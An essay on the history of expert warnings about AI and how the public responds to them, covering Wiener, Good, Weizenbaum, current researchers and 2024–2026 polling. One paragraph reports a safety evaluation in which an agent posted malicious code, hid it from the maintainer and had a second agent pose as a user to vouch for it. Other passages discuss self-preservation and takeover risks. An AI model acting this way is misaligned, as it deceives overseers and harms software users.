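# Public Attention to Expert Warnings about AI, and Who Gets Heard

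## The warnings, the people who give them, and what counts as public engagement

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. Since before the field had a name, a few of the people closest to it have warned publicly that it could do grave harm. Public attention to them has come and gone. In 2026 many people tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few name it as their country's biggest problem. It has still become an election issue, largely through local fights over data centers, the warehouses of computers that run it. Whether the public ignores the experts, as is often claimed, depends on what the experts have said, how far they agree, and what counts as paying attention.

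A warning is a public statement, by someone who claims relevant knowledge, that AI may cause serious harm unless someone acts. Experts are people with recognised knowledge of AI or its effects. They include machine-learning researchers (who build systems that learn from data), social scientists, philosophers and company insiders, meaning current or former employees or founders of firms that build advanced AI. These people know different things, so an expert on one risk may have no special authority on another. For example, a sociologist who has studied welfare-fraud software for ten years has no special authority on whether a future machine could escape its operators.

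### Four kinds of warning

Some warnings concern harms AI already causes, including biased decisions, fraud, lost work and harm to vulnerable users. Social scientists give these warnings, as do computer scientists who study systems already in use, such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, and clinicians who see how chatbots affect patients.

Warnings about misuse concern people who use AI against others, through cyberattacks, weapons, surveillance or propaganda. Security researchers and insiders now make most of these warnings, but the idea is old. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician made famous by *Cybernetics* and its successors, described machines "helpless by themselves" that a group of people might use to control everyone else. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) reprints the passage.

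The debate over mass unemployment is mainly among economists and other social scientists, though heads of AI companies have recently joined it. Machine-learning researchers, philosophers and insiders warn of loss of human control, in which machines pursue ends nobody chose and people are unable to stop them. The extreme form of this warning concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, traces these warnings back to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951.

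The four headings overlap. *TASRA* sorts harms by what the makers of a system intended, and has a separate type for harms that no single institution is mainly responsible for, which could fall under any of the four. In an earlier article for *Fortune*, *Will the computer outwit man?*, the journalist Burck (1964) identified three fears about computers: that they would throw people out of work, that they would outthink people and reduce them to a humiliating role, and that their neat answers would tempt people to hand over moral decisions. The third fear does not fit neatly into today's lists, and it got Joseph Weizenbaum into trouble twelve years later.

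### Wiener and the man who wrote the checkers program

Wiener taught at MIT and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes him recalling that he resolved to move from secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. He had difficulty finding an audience. In a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he called labor-union officials, whose members had most to lose from automation, "totally unprepared" for the larger questions it raised.

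Wiener's fullest warning about control began as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener started with a machine that played checkers. It kept a record of past games and from time to time adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position to match the games that had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat its programmer. A machine can therefore develop beyond its designer's understanding. It also works faster than its designer can think, and Wiener concluded that human criticism of it might come too late to matter.

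Wiener worried about the speed of machines because they would pursue exactly the goals they were given, even if those goals were not what people wanted. A machine trained on war games would learn to win by the rules of the game, and if those rules failed to capture what the country wanted, it might win on points at the expense of the country's survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire.

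Wiener also complained that the public "pooh-poohed" the danger. He thought people did so because they believed that a machine can produce only what has been put into it, and inferred that machines must stay obedient.

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written the best-known learning program for checkers, so he was the leading authority on Wiener's own example. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

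This is nearly word for word the opinion Wiener had attributed to popular ignorance, so a reader of *Science* who dismissed his warning in 1960 was agreeing with an expert.

Samuel seems to have answered a claim that Wiener did not need. Wiener could grant that the machine has no will and that its intentions all derive from the programmer's, since his bottle factory has no will either. Derived intentions can still produce results the programmer never wanted, and Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" leave plenty of room for that. Samuel did have a relevant argument, which was that people would have to know more in order to build cleverer machines, and their control would grow with their knowledge. He held to this view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that building a reasonable copy of the brain, the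 one route he could see to an independent machine, was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good broke German codes with Turing during the war. He also knew the cliché form of Samuel's line, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do except when it goes wrong, and thought it had "begun to wear thin". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build the equal of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equal of the baby Newton for a little more.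 They could then educate that machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a better one, after which science would advance explosively. He guessed this would happen in 1978, and he wanted a single such machine under the control of the United Nations.

By 1965 Good had condensed this into the argument that people still quote. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The filmmaker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who retell the argument usually leave out two parts of the paper. Good opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. And he called it the last invention people need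 ever make only on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper was therefore at most half a warning, since it recommended building the machine and raised the danger only in that condition.

Few people outside the field had a chance to notice it. The paper grew out of talks at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles and at a meeting of electrical engineers, according to Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. It came out in a technical annual, *Advances in Computers*, and You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good* reports that it drew little attention for years. Good later changed his mind. Barrat found an autobiographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" should now be replaced by "extinction", because international competition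 would keep anyone from stopping.

A different AI warning from the same years did reach the public. In 1964 thirty-four intellectuals, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, signed a statement on automation and unemployment called *The Triple Revolution*. The journal Modern Age counted more than five hundred newspapers and magazines that discussed it within a year. Burck knew of the group, though he dismissed it as "offbeat" and noisy. The statement may have drawn attention because it concerned people's jobs, but its signatories were also famous and addressed the nation, while Good addressed engineers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the delivery.

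### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. It picked keywords out of what a person typed and turned them into questions, much as some psychotherapists do. People confided in it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum was appalled when a psychiatrist proposed using such programs on patients. He explained his concerns to general readers in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

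The computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized Weizenbaum's warning as a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience can't be put into words, so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. This argument does not involve computers taking over. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, insisted that he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but he held that its intelligence would still be alien and that people who let it counsel them would come to think of themselves as objects.

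Weizenbaum's colleagues replied quickly, and much of what they wrote was about his tone. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, a colleague at MIT's AI laboratory who signed himself BEN (1976) found important concerns behind its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". Buchanan thought Wiener had raised the same concerns in less inflammatory language. He also had a substantive objection to Weizenbaum's view that scientists need not give reasons for abandoning dangerous research. He asked how the public could then decide anything sensibly.

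Weizenbaum had warned that machines able to recognise speech would make mass eavesdropping easy. McCarthy treated this as a political smear on the Pentagon, but the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg was more generous on this point, calling such concerns "very real". Much of the lively argument over the warning took place where ordinary readers could not see it. On his copy of *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg noted that the *New York Times Book Review* had solicited and accepted the piece but, to the best of his knowledge, had not printed it. Computer scientists, meanwhile, were reading one another's reviews over the early networks. In September Lederberg (1976) suggested telling readers of a planned Stanford reprint that the reviews "have already been widely discussed" on these networks.

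Weizenbaum was able to air his views in public. He told the *New York Times* in 1977 that he was a heretic. His daughter told *Smithsonian* magazine that after he moved back to Germany in 1996, he found an audience that treated him as a public intellectual.

### What the experts disagree about now

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. They now disagree about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

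Hinton restated his case in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. His main reason is that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things", and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped devise the standard method of training models on human ratings, spoke at the same event and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Bengio puts more weight on agency, arguing that systems trained to pursue goals in the world may acquire the goal of preserving themselves. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without acting.

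LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." His first reason is that language models lack the grasp of the physical world, the memory and the planning that real intelligence needs. His second, which is recognisably Samuel's position, is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, so engineers can build in objectives and guardrails.

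Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also disagree with Hinton, but for different reasons. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that powerful methods may arrive quickly, but organisations take decades to rebuild their work around them, and during that time people can keep control by ordinary means such as audits, access limits and fail-safes. They doubt the warnings about takeover, but they are prominent voices on present harms because both have spent years exposing AI products that do not work and harm people.

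In Toronto, Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. When the human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems cannot plan, and it looks a lot like that of Wiener's literal-minded machine. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who could fairly reply that tighter permissions would have stopped the agent. Their real disagreement with Hinton is about whether permissions would still stop a much more capable agent, and no test of a present system can settle that.

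### Four steps of engagement

Suppose a bookkeeper in Ohio sees Hinton on television. A month later a pollster asks her what dangers AI might bring, and she says that it could get out of control. She has shown awareness on the strictest measure, because she named the risk without being given a list. Recognising it when the pollster reads it out is a much lower bar. The pollster asks how worried she is and she says "very", which is concern. When asked what will decide her vote, she talks about grocery prices and the cost of her mother's care. Salience is how high an issue ranks against others in a person's mind or vote, so the risk has low salience for her. She takes no action, since she doesn't write to anyone or join anything.

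Her neighbour has never heard of Hinton. He speaks against a data center at a council meeting because he expects it to raise his electricity bill, and he votes on that issue. He has acted on AI without taking the first step on the risk Hinton described. A count of angry residents would therefore include him, so it would not be a measure of public alarm over loss of control.

The claim that the public ignores the experts has to be split into three questions before it can be tested against evidence. The first is whether there is a gap, and between the public and which experts, since a person unmoved by Hinton may simply agree with LeCun. The second is at which step the gap opens, since someone who has never heard a warning needs something different from someone who has heard and believes it but has more immediate worries, such as rent. The third is who or what produces the gap. The early cases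 suggest different answers. Wiener met a rebuttal from the best-placed expert alive, Good spoke mostly to engineers, and a newspaper accepted a review of Weizenbaum's book that the reviewer never saw in print. None of these cases can be blamed simply on the public not listening.

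## How expert and public views of AI risk compare

Pew Research Center made one of the most direct comparisons of public and expert views in 2024, when it put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who work on AI. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the experts were much more optimistic. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts said AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

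The public is also more pessimistic than experts about jobs, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the gap at 50 points, based on the shares who think AI will improve how people do their jobs (73% of experts and 23% of the public). The gap is 25 points on whether there will be fewer jobs, which is what most people mean by the threat to work (64% of the public expected fewer, compared with 39% of experts). Experts are more pessimistic about some occupations, such as truck driving, where 62% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

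The two groups had similar levels of concern about several present harms. Seventy percent of the experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The public is more concerned about AI than the experts Pew surveyed, whereas people who complain of public indifference assume the reverse. They are usually thinking of Hinton or Bengio, whose views are far from the average in Pew's expert sample.

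### Who answered as an expert

Pew defined experts broadly. The researchers listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from engineering to business, policy and ethics, and invited those living in the United States to take an online survey. The sample therefore mixes machine-learning researchers with social scientists, ethicists and people who apply AI in companies. Many of the people asked about unemployment, for example, have never studied labour markets.

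Non-response bias is error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the people who don't. In surveys of the general public, pollsters can partly correct it by weighting. If too few young men answer, for example, pollsters give more weight to the answers of those who did. To do this, they need to know how many young men there are in the population. Nobody has a census of AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the experts who responded.

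Pew's figures give an idea of how much the experts' sex ratio could matter. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three in four respondents must have been men. If half had been women and each sex had answered the same way, the overall figure would have been about 50%. That is still far above the public's 17%, and even the female experts were about twice as likely as the public to expect a positive effect, so the sex ratio can't explain the gap. An unmeasured bias might explain more of it, since people who have soured on AI may have left the field or may ignore survey invitations.

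Pew's comparison mostly covered AI's effects in general. The best-known expert figures on extinction are older and come from AI Impacts, a research group in California. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, with a response rate of about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

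AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15%, so its results may not reflect the views of everyone it contacted. Suppose 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. They would make up 6% of everyone contacted. The 85% who didn't respond might all agree with them or all disagree, so the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but the true share could still be well above or below 40%.

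The researchers' answers also depended on wording. AI Impacts asked some of them about a narrower event, extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Odd results in public polls therefore don't necessarily show that the public is ignorant.

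### What the experts forecast

The newest expert figures are forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts and members of the public to put numbers on particular developments. In the 68 forecasts that Stanford HAI summarised, experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public's figure was 10%. (The AI Index's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, which must be a mistake, because the same chapter puts the two groups 8.2 points apart.) Experts expected 30% of American adults to use an AI companion every day by 2040, and the public expected 20%. For the same year, experts put the odds of a transformative technological event 30 points higher than the public did. But the public gave higher forecasts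 than the experts for AI's electricity use and for its odds of solving a major mathematical problem.

Taken with Pew's results, this suggests that experts expect AI to move faster, do more good and do less harm than the public does. The combination is strange because the warnings of Wiener, Good and Hinton all depend on machines becoming very capable. If many people expect slower progress than the experts do and are still more worried, their worry probably did not come from those arguments. Lost work, false information and children talking to chatbots are enough to make a person gloomy about AI, even without superintelligence.

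Pew surveyed its experts in 2024, and the public has since become more pessimistic about AI's effect on work. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70% of people in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year before. Fewer feared for their own jobs, but that share also rose, from 21% to 30%. Semafor reports that in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, nearly eight in ten expected fewer American jobs over the next decade and 6% expected more. Some experts may well have changed their minds since 2024 too, so the 25-point gap on jobs could now be wider or narrower.

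Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who are more excited than concerned has halved, from 18% to 9%.

### From 73 percent to 1 percent

American polls from 2026 give widely varying figures for public worry about AI. The highest commonly used figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants more public attention to existential risk ("xrisk"), published the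 latest result from its series of small surveys in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The lowest figure comes from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table the company updates monthly.

| What people had to do | Answer counted | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
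| List three events that could cause human extinction | AI, robots or computers among the three | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Say whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | Likely | 27% | Jain |
| Pick their two most important issues | AI among the two | 6% | Jain |
| Name the country's most important problem | Advancement of computers or technology | 1% | Gallup |

One person could give the answers in all five rows without contradicting herself. Suppose she puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 5%, like the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey. That risk is frightening, so she tells Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Asked for three ways humanity might end, she names nuclear war, a pandemic and AI. She tells The Argument that extinction is unlikely, which is consistent with her 5% estimate. Her two top issues are prices and health care, and when Gallup asks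 for the most important problem, she names the government.

Quinnipiac's question is easy to agree with because it names the risk for respondents and asks only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. YouGov's is harder to agree with. It asked how concerned people were that a technology will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov both said "will" and did not name AI, so the polls can't show how much of the 32-point difference comes from each change.

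The 73% figure also doesn't measure which dangers people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked the same respondents which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Many of those who fear for human survival may be thinking of misuse, which is a different danger from the one in Hinton's warning.

Journalists can add to the confusion by reporting perceived risk as fear, since a person can judge that a risk is moderate without being frightened of it. In September, *Politico* published a poll about AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to report the same result but calls it fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans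 Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) calls it terror.

Poll results depend on the answer options as well as the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. He also noticed that many people choose a middle answer when they can. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited", and 37% chose it in June 2026, leaving 52% negative and 9% positive. Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without mentioning a middle answer, and 53% said more harm while 34% said more good. The questions differ in other ways, but the negative shares are nearly the same. Going by these two polls, most people in the middle are mild optimists, so it would be misleading to report that only 9% of Americans like AI.

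Pollsters who ask similar questions get similar answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 40% of adults expected AI's effect on society over 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. In June and July the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years, and 39% expected it to be negative and 18% positive. The wide spread in the table therefore comes mostly from differences in the questions and only a little from chance.

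Many people also have no settled view. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of the public says "not sure" to some AI questions when Pew offers that answer. In a 2025 survey of all fifty states, reproduced by Stanford HAI, more than a third of respondents were not sure whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and 41% chose "not far enough". But when Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little so far, 68% said yes and only 1% were unsure.

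Annenberg also interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, which gives a rare measure of how firm these opinions are. The correlation between people's two answers would be 1 if everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer were no guide to the second. For AI's expected effect on the country, it was 0.64. Many people had changed their answers, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall result hardly moved, with 42% negative in the spring and 39% in the summer. Opinions that shift this much in four months, with nobody trying to change them, will also shift with the wording of a question.

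### Counting the people who think of AI unprompted

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has tried to measure unprompted awareness of extinction risk from AI by asking people to list, in order, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI, or something close such as robots or computers, counts as aware, but "technology" doesn't count. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest wave, which followed a summer of news about misbehaving AI agents.

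Each wave has about 300 respondents, so 24% is about 72 people and 34% is about 102. If the Observatory repeatedly surveyed 300 Americans at random, and a third of the country was aware, 95% of its results would fall within about 5 points of the true figure. A comparison between two waves includes the error of both, so the margin of error for the rise from 24% to 34% is about 7 points. The rise is larger than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 12% to 15% is about nine people and falls within its margin of 5 to 6 points, so awareness may not have risen at all that year. The rise from 15% to 24% is larger than its margin, and the rise from 7% to 12% is only just larger.

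These calculations assume a random sample, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and no formula gives the error this introduces. If people on Prolific have always followed technology more closely than the general public, every figure in the series is too high, but the trend could still be real. If the mix of people on the site has changed since 2022, that could explain part of the trend. The Observatory's author doesn't regard the 34% on its own as "a very meaningful number" and trusts the direction of the trend more than the level, which seems right.

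When the 24% result came out, readers objected that a person could know the case for AI risk well and still think three other dangers more likely. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that this would rarely matter, since very few people seriously worry about three other extinction risks. That seems less certain, given how easily nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids come to mind.

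A respondent who fills the three places with those counts as unaware, so the method understates awareness in that way. It also overstates awareness in another, because the question prompts respondents to think about human extinction, which few people do unless asked.

### Voters who expect extinction and rank other things first

The Argument's poll is useful because it asked the same registered voters about both extinction risk and their top issues. 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their two top issues. 25% said extinction was likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

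If 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, and 2 of those 6 points are voters who expect extinction, the other 4 points come from the 73% who don't call extinction likely. So about 7% of those who expect extinction rank AI as a top issue, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the two groups could be equally likely to rank AI as a top issue, or the first could be about twice as likely as the second. Even so, expecting AI to end humanity seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority, and most of those who do seem to have other reasons.

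According to Jain's headline, these voters don't care, but the poll isn't enough to establish that. Some may consider AI their third most important issue but could choose only two. Others may have answered "likely" without much thought, since agreeing with a frightening statement has no consequences for them. Anyone who meant it literally would have reason to rank almost everything else lower, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of the electorate meant it that way. Both explanations probably apply, but they can't be separated using this poll.

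### Other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI, so polls of Americans are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) draws on a survey in 32 countries. Most Americans called AI's effect on society today mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. They were more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about disinformation and the job market, and the most likely of all to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most. However, American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally.

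Stanford HAI report that in the previous year's Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 52% said AI products made them nervous and 59% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. Some of the difference between countries may come from the samples. Stanford HAI warn that another international survey, conducted online, included too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and the Ipsos survey may have a similar problem.

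*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, the pattern is reversed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who like AI may use it more. In either case, AI use probably isn't what makes people in wealthy countries worried.

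### Where the gap opens

Gallup asks Americans what they think is "the most important problem facing this country today", offers no list, and lets them give more than one answer. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. One percent named the advancement of computers or technology. Some people who worry about AI may say "jobs" or "energy" instead, which Gallup counts separately, but only 1% named unemployment and less than 0.5% named energy, so adding them all would bring the total to about 2%.

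The technology figure stood between zero and 1% in the tables that Gallup (2024) published in the spring of 2024, and it has hardly moved since. In the month those tables came out, the Existential Risk Observatory found that 15% of its respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction, a share that has since more than doubled. Similarly, among The Argument's voters, those who expected extinction were hardly more likely than the rest to put AI among their top issues.

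On this evidence, public awareness of the extreme risk is incomplete but growing. Most people say they are concerned when a pollster raises the subject, but they don't rank it above other problems. The claim that the public ignores the experts is therefore wrong about concern, since the public is if anything more concerned than the experts Pew surveyed, but it is much closer to the truth about priorities.

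Concern about almost any issue, not only AI, looks lower when people have to think of the issue themselves and choose it over others. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that 73% of adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem for the country in April 2026, the same percentage as Quinnipiac found worried about human survival. In Gallup's open question that month, 3% named health care and 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, after decades of warnings from scientists.

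## Why worry about AI seldom becomes a priority

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but only about one in a hundred names it as the country's main problem. Psychologists, economists and campaigners have several explanations for why people give a worry such low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) combines three of them into an argument about extinction warnings.

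Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, famous scientists have warned about extinction in the world's press, most visibly in a short statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, but no mass movement followed. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to people lacking personal reference points for the danger, avoiding thoughts of death, and misjudging exponential growth. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, which did better than extinction in their message tests. Such campaigns could lead to laws on safety testing, audits and liability, which might limit the extreme risks too.

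They admit that their use of the psychology is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The case for each barrier therefore rests mostly on research into other topics.

### Distance and missing reference points

People tend to think about distant events in the abstract and near ones in detail, so a danger that seems far off in time or remote from their own lives affects them less. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a related finding, the self-reference effect. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist T. B. Rogers and his colleagues asked people questions about adjectives. People later remembered an adjective more often if they had been asked whether it described them. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so they can't connect a warning about one to a memory of their own.

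Remembering adjectives is very different from deciding which issues to vote on. People also have some reference points for AI. Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a notable share of people answering open-ended questions about AI mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Trippenbach and colleagues know about the films but think they make the danger look like fiction.

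If distance in time were the main obstacle, telling people that the danger is close should worry them more. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work, and support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment can't isolate the effect of distance, because changing the date also changed how believable the forecast was.

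*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments that avoid this problem, though neither was about AI risk. Participants worked with an AI system on a personal story in which a distant policy risk had come true. They felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's account of it, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect on their policy views varied much more. It was 0.54 standard deviations on satellite cybersecurity, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group, and 0.16 on science funding, enough to reach about the 56th. Making a risk feel close can therefore change minds, though how much depends on the subject, and a date in a news story probably doesn't make a risk feel close.

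### Thoughts of death

Terror management theory holds that awareness of death would overwhelm people if they had no defences against it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes how people who are consciously thinking about death suppress the thought, for example by turning off a report on the death toll, or tell themselves they aren't in a high-risk group. Once the thought has left their minds, the theory predicts that they will cling harder to their culture's values and to their self-esteem. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention but that most will then dismiss it.

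In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, American participants rate an essay that criticises the United States. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will rate it more harshly. An early analysis of 277 experiments of this general kind found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions, a respectable effect size for psychology.

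The effect has since proved hard to reproduce. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, failed to repeat a classic 1994 result in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants, with or without help from the original researchers. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, reported five more failures. In one of their studies, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, a scenario close to the one in an extinction warning. Their later judgments did not differ significantly from those of people who had written about dental pain, although the groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect.

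*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies of how people react to reminders of death. It concluded that some of the effects are real, many may be spurious, and future researchers should assume a correlation of 0.18. At that size, the reminders would account for about 3% of the variation in people's reactions.

A recent result that partly supports the theory also complicates the argument about AI. *Registered Replication Report*, a 2025 project by Rife and colleagues, found in 22 laboratories that reminders of death do bring death to mind, most strongly when there is no delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this contradicts the usual account, in which people suppress such thoughts at once and the thoughts return later. Suppression matters most for extinction warnings, since people who push the thought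 away would have no reason to act on it.

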